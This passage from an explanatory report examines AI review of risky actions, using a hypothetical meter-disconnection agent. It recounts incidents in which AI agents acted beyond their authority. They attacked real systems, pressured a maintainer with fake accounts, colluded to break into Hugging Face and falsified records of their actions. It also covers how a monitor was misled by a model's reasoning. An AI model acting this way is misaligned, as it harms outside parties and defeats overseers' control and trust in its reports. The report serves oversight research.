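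### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

None of the three detailed tests measured whether a model can correctly approve or refuse research protocols. Hey and colleagues asked for issues and improvements but not a verdict. The British researchers checked information sheets against published standards, and Fukataki and colleagues left judgement for a later phase of their project. Nobody appears to have published a test that compares a model's decisions on protocols with answers known to be right.

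Newer models have replaced all the ones named in these tests, and Seah calls GPT-4o "now-retired". Current models would probably find more omissions and issues, but it appears that no one had published a test of a 2026 model on research ethics review by early December 2026. The closest recent work concerns other tasks. *Navigating the ethical landscape of scholarly publishing* tested Gemini and DeepSeek in late 2025 on disputes over who should count as an author, which concern credit rather than danger.

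Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which the computer scientist James Zou and collaborators gave human reviewers AI help on about 20,000 reviews. Zou concludes from this line of research that AI is very good at spotting gaps but that people are still needed for judgement calls. This matches the pattern in the ethics tests, although peer reviewers judge the quality of the science and seldom have to decide whether it could cause deaths.

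A fair test of judgement needs cases with known answers, such as GAO's fake surgical device. That case may be in recent models' training data, so examiners would have to invent new ones. They would also have to invent harmless studies, to detect a model that objects to everything. Some cases have no known answer because sensible committees disagree, as they did over opt-out consent for premature babies. Examiners could still use these to check whether a model recognises the disagreement or presents one side as settled.

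### Consistent without being correct

Porsdam Mann and colleagues would validate their model partly by comparing its output with the board's decisions on similar cases. Close agreement would show that the model imitates the board well, but a perfect imitation would also approve any dangerous studies that the board had approved.

Suppose a board wrongly approves 20% of dangerous plans, and its mistakes are random. If ten retailers submit the same dangerous plan, either to this board or to ten separate boards like it, at least one refusal is almost certain, and that could expose the danger. A model that follows precedent would refuse all ten if the precedent is sound, but approve all ten if it is mistaken. The model could have the same 20% error rate overall, but its errors would repeatedly affect the same kind of household.

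Training a model for each board could also preserve the differences between boards. Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept that their models may not make boards agree with one another, especially about subjective risks such as damage to reputation, though each board's own decisions might become more consistent over time.

To keep boards from copying past errors, Seah proposes that earlier decisions should not be binding. Members could depart from a decision for a good reason and disregard any they now consider mistaken. Periodic audits could look for biased decisions, and staff could label these in the database. These measures only work for errors that somebody has recognised. For example, if the retailer's board approved a disconnection that hurt someone who never complained, the approval would remain in the records as a good precedent.

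Gaps in the records may also bias the model. If a board has seldom reviewed research on some group of people, the model may learn to overlook dangers to them. Seah argues that bias is easier to correct in a model than in a person, because developers can measure a model's outputs and retrain it, whereas a reviewer who is told about a bias may still have it. That is a good reason to test models for bias. For example, a regulator could submit the same case twice, changing only the language a household speaks, and see whether the model's advice changes. It could hardly do this with a committee, which would remember the first version. But the regulator could test only for biases it already suspected.

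### Over-reliance and responsibility

Board members may think less carefully about a study if they believe the model has already done the hard part. Porsdam Mann and colleagues recommend training, clear rules on when human judgement takes precedence, and reminders that the model can be wrong. Reminders would probably do little, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved. The proposal may even encourage deference, because members would start by reading the model's report, which includes a tentative assessment of the risks. They could instead write down their own view before reading the report.

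Deference would also spoil the plan for improving the model. Auditors would compare its advice with the board's final decisions, and developers would use the differences to retrain it. If members simply accepted the advice, there would be no differences and the model would look faultless.

Seah suggests that some deference to a model might be warranted if it proved accurate and the board had little expertise in ethics. Kusterbeck reports that Seah also worries that members without this expertise may be unable to question the model's output. A nurse on the retailer's board could correct a model that overestimated an oxygen machine's battery life, but might struggle to answer a fluent argument that collecting debts justifies the danger. Before deferring to that argument, the nurse would need evidence that the model judges such risks well, and researchers have not yet tested that ability.

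Brian Earp, another co-author of the proposal, asks who would be responsible if the AI missed something important. Mohammad Hosseini argues that people must keep the decision. "Those value-laden decisions can't be delegated to algorithms," Hosseini says in Advarra's *New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific Guidance in Research Oversight* (2026). Two of Hosseini's co-authors work for Advarra, which sells human review but could cut its costs by automating it. Seah expects commercial boards to adopt the technology first, and Zhao reports in *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* (2025) that critics are uneasy about how such boards would use it.

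Seah leaves legal liability to lawyers and legislators, and asks how often anyone has actually traced harm to a participant back to a board's decision. A human signature at least identifies someone to question. But if a reviewer spent one minute on each of the day's 54 disconnections and always accepted the model's advice, a bereaved family would learn from the signature who had been on duty, but very little about who had judged the risk.

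## Cases in which review was missing, advisory or not asked

Even a reviewer with perfect judgement could not protect the households if the retailer were free to ignore its decisions. Review needs at least four things besides good judgement:

- Binding force: the action cannot go ahead after a refusal, or before the principal has made the changes the reviewer requires.
- Independent facts: the reviewer can check the important facts without relying on the agent or its principal.
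- Separate judgement: someone other than the acting agent decides whether the action is acceptable.
- Coverage: every action that needs review reaches the reviewer.

Four incidents that became public in 2025 and 2026 each test one of these conditions. They show how safeguards can fail but not how often, because they drew attention only when something went wrong. They also cannot prove that better review would have prevented the harm. In three of them, the models had been told to break into a computer system as part of a security test, so their behavior is a poor guide to how often an agent that manages overdue accounts would misbehave.

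The public rarely hears about harms that review prevented, so a collection of scandals leaves out review's successes. It also leaves out good projects that reviewers wrongly stopped.

### Binding force and the Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on Reddit between November 2024 and March 2025, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). They used r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. AI-run accounts joined the arguments without disclosing that they were AI. They posted more than a thousand comments, as 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* revealed, and some accounts claimed to be a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. A separate AI system guessed people's age, race, location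 and politics from their earlier posts to make the replies more persuasive.

An ethics committee had considered the project beforehand. The researchers applied in April 2024 with four studies of whether AI could reduce polarisation in political discussion, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Swissinfo reports that only one of the four involved AI bots. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

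In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, a university spokesperson explains that the ethics committee only makes recommendations and that researchers are responsible for their own projects. The researchers did not tell the Reddit forum's users or moderators about the experiment. Reddit's chief lawyer said that it broke both the company's rules and the forum's.

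Making the advice binding would have helped only where it was specific. The researchers could have argued that any disclosure would spoil the experiment, so informing people "as much as possible" meant not informing them at all. The advice on platform rules was much less open to interpretation, and the study could not have gone ahead in this form if following it had been a condition of approval. Similarly, if a board issued a binding order to disconnect homes "as carefully as possible", the retailer could evade it much more easily than an order to send a technician to each home first.

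The plan may also have changed after the committee saw it. The forum's moderators said the researchers switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without going back to the committee. The university did not address this in its statement to 404 Media. If the moderators are right, binding approval of the original plan would not have been enough without a duty to submit changes. American boards impose that duty under the Common Rule.

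Swiss law has stricter requirements for some research, but they probably did not apply here. The University of Zurich's *Wegleitung für Ethik Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), a guide for applicants to the committee, explains that the Human Research Act covers studies that seek general knowledge about human diseases or the structure and function of the body. Whether the act applies depends on a study's aim, not its methods, so research on political persuasion would seem to fall outside it, however much deception it involved. A law on AI agents that worked this way could exempt the retailer because it aimed to collect debts. Whether such a law applies should instead depend on what the action could do to people.

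After the experiment became public, the university said the committee intended to review studies more strictly and consult online communities before experiments on their platforms. The university also promised to examine its review procedures. The researchers decided not to publish their results. The principal investigator received a warning, but Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study. The university does not appear to have published the outcome of its inquiry.

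Consulting the moderators would have been an improvement, because they could have told the committee that the forum's rules prohibited the plan. But nothing in the university's statement would stop a future researcher from ignoring the committee's stricter advice.

### Independent facts and Anthropic's security tests

In their instructions to the AI system that profiled people, the Zurich researchers falsely stated that the participants had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data. An AI reviewer that relied on the same instructions would have had little reason to object.

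In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, the model was given a fictional target to break into and told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

In the most serious incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to inspect them. One of these systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a real company's database.

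Even a reviewer more ethical than the model would have made the same mistake if given the same briefing. Approving the package for publication would have been reasonable based on that briefing, because a malicious package in a simulated repository cannot hurt anyone.

Anthropic tested whether its monitoring systems would have caught the incidents. One new monitor, which examines a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. However, Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably block such behaviour, and that the AI reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode would have stopped two of the three incidents it studied in depth. That reviewer may have done better because it does not read the agent's explanations.

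In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models regularly called the internet a simulation. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. In one experiment, it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results the model had received during the incident, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only three cases, or about 1%.

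This is a good reason to give a reviewer the raw evidence without the agent's interpretation. But the fresh copies were also answering a direct question, which may explain part of the difference. A copy that called everything real would have scored 100%, so the same test should also be run on simulations.

The simplest protection would have been to check whether the test machine could reach the internet. The same applies to the retailer, where an engineer might tell both the agent and its reviewer that they are working on a training copy of the metering system when they are connected to the real one. The reviewer could find out by asking the meter operator whether a few of the serial numbers on the list belong to meters in people's homes. The engineer, if asked again, would probably give the same wrong answer.

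Stating facts clearly can also change what an agent does. In reruns of the Mythos 5 incident, hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention that possibility but did not significantly change its actions. When the researchers plainly stated that the model had reached a live system on the public internet, it never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

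In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target. None of the prompts in the four incidents listed the systems that the models were allowed to attack, so a reviewer who compared the action with the prompt would have found no rule against it. The reviewer would have needed a list of permitted targets, confirmed by the organisations that owned them.

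### Separate judgement and the UK tests

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered that agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its security challenges. UK AISI had run the challenge 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, as it normally did, and that Mythos 5 ran without the safeguards Anthropic includes in its general releases.

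In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused it, according to the institute's account in Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*.

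The institute's researchers then recreated the situation in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). They stopped the run just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its work so far, adding as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. From that point, they either let the model continue with its task or asked it whether the attack would hurt a real person and whether the task allowed it.

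With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that the attack would be harmful and was not allowed. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people.

A model may recognise that an action is harmful and still take it. If a separate reviewer assessed the action, and the system blocked anything the reviewer called harmful, recognising the harm would stop the action. The reviewer would also have no unfinished task that gave it a reason to approve the action.

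Asking the acting model to think again seems to work much less well. Anthropic tried this with Mythos 5 in its own incident. When the model admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7% of cases, and in 56% it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. When asked soon after it chose its plan, the model acknowledged possible effects on real systems in up to about 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, that share was close to zero. A reviewer who consults the agent should therefore do so before the work is well under way.

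The British results do not prove that a separate reviewer would have stopped the attack. Mythos 5 usually recognised the harm only after it was given about four additional pieces of information. A second copy of the model, reviewing the attack with only the facts available in the original incident, might well have approved it.

The wording of the question also affected the results. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in three models instead of six. They had chosen questions that asked directly about the danger, whereas a reviewer who sees only a proposed code change must first think of the right question.

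Even the separate answers contained bad reasoning. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favored the view that the maintainer was simulated. Using a second copy of the same model would separate the roles but might preserve the bias. Because the answers had no effect on whether the attack went ahead, the experiment did not test how a reviewer with real authority would decide.

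The maintainer's refusal is more direct evidence for separate judgement. The maintainer knew the project independently, had the power to reject the code, and stopped that particular act despite pressure from the fake accounts. But the maintainer was also the target, and so had a strong reason to be careful. The retailer's households have a similar interest in stopping a mistake, but they cannot refuse a command sent to their meter.

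Better agents might eventually make some of this review unnecessary. In a further set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for Claude Opus 5.5. But the newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that they were being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement would remain in real use.

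### Coverage and the Hugging Face break-in

Ethics review protects nobody if the agent never asks for it, even when the review is binding, well informed and independent. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a security benchmark with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Many had tasks that could not be completed as intended. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

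These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long, and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, though these agents were often unreliable. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded any assessment of how well the company's safeguards worked. The investigation is therefore better evidence of what the agents under investigation did than of which control would have stopped them.

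METR concluded that the agents were mainly seeking information about how the benchmark would score their work. They often recognised that the break-in was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this seldom stopped them. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

OpenAI had made a decision about the experiments as a whole. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the company paused some evaluations, dealt with a weakness in its systems and approved a restart on 7 July. But nobody could have considered the break-in then, because no one had proposed it. Similarly, if a board approved the retailer's use of an agent in January, it could not have considered a new way to switch off meters that the agent found in March.

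None of the agents reported the problem to anyone. A search of the transcripts found only three to six that considered alerting a person. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, others that they had no way to do it. Giving agents an easy way to contact a reviewer would remove the second reason, but a safeguard that agents choose whether to use will miss the cases where they wrongly decide not to.

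Some agents did ask one another for approval. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access, and asked the others to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the email because it would be a form of manipulation, and the first agent obeyed. This shows that one agent can restrain another, but the vetoing agent probably took part in the same attack and judged only the question it received. In another case, an agent announced a plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when nobody replied.

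Review covers an agent's actions more reliably when the agent cannot act without a reviewer's permission, as in some published designs. But this works only for the routes that the designers have closed. OpenAI's agents sent their messages through a service meant for installing software, which its developers had not designed to keep users apart.

An agent's own record of its work is also a weak basis for checking the coverage of review. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their actions. METR saw only small tests of this, but could not rule out more elaborate cases. A running total meant to catch split batches would also miss those split across a large group of agents, unless it covered all of the retailer's agents together.

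To check that all the retailer's disconnections went through review, a regulator could compare the number that reviewers approved each day with the number of meters that the meter operator recorded as switched off. If reviewers had approved 50 disconnections and 53 meters had switched off, someone would need to contact the other three homes at once. The difference might be due to a fault, or to a way of switching off meters that reviewers could not see.
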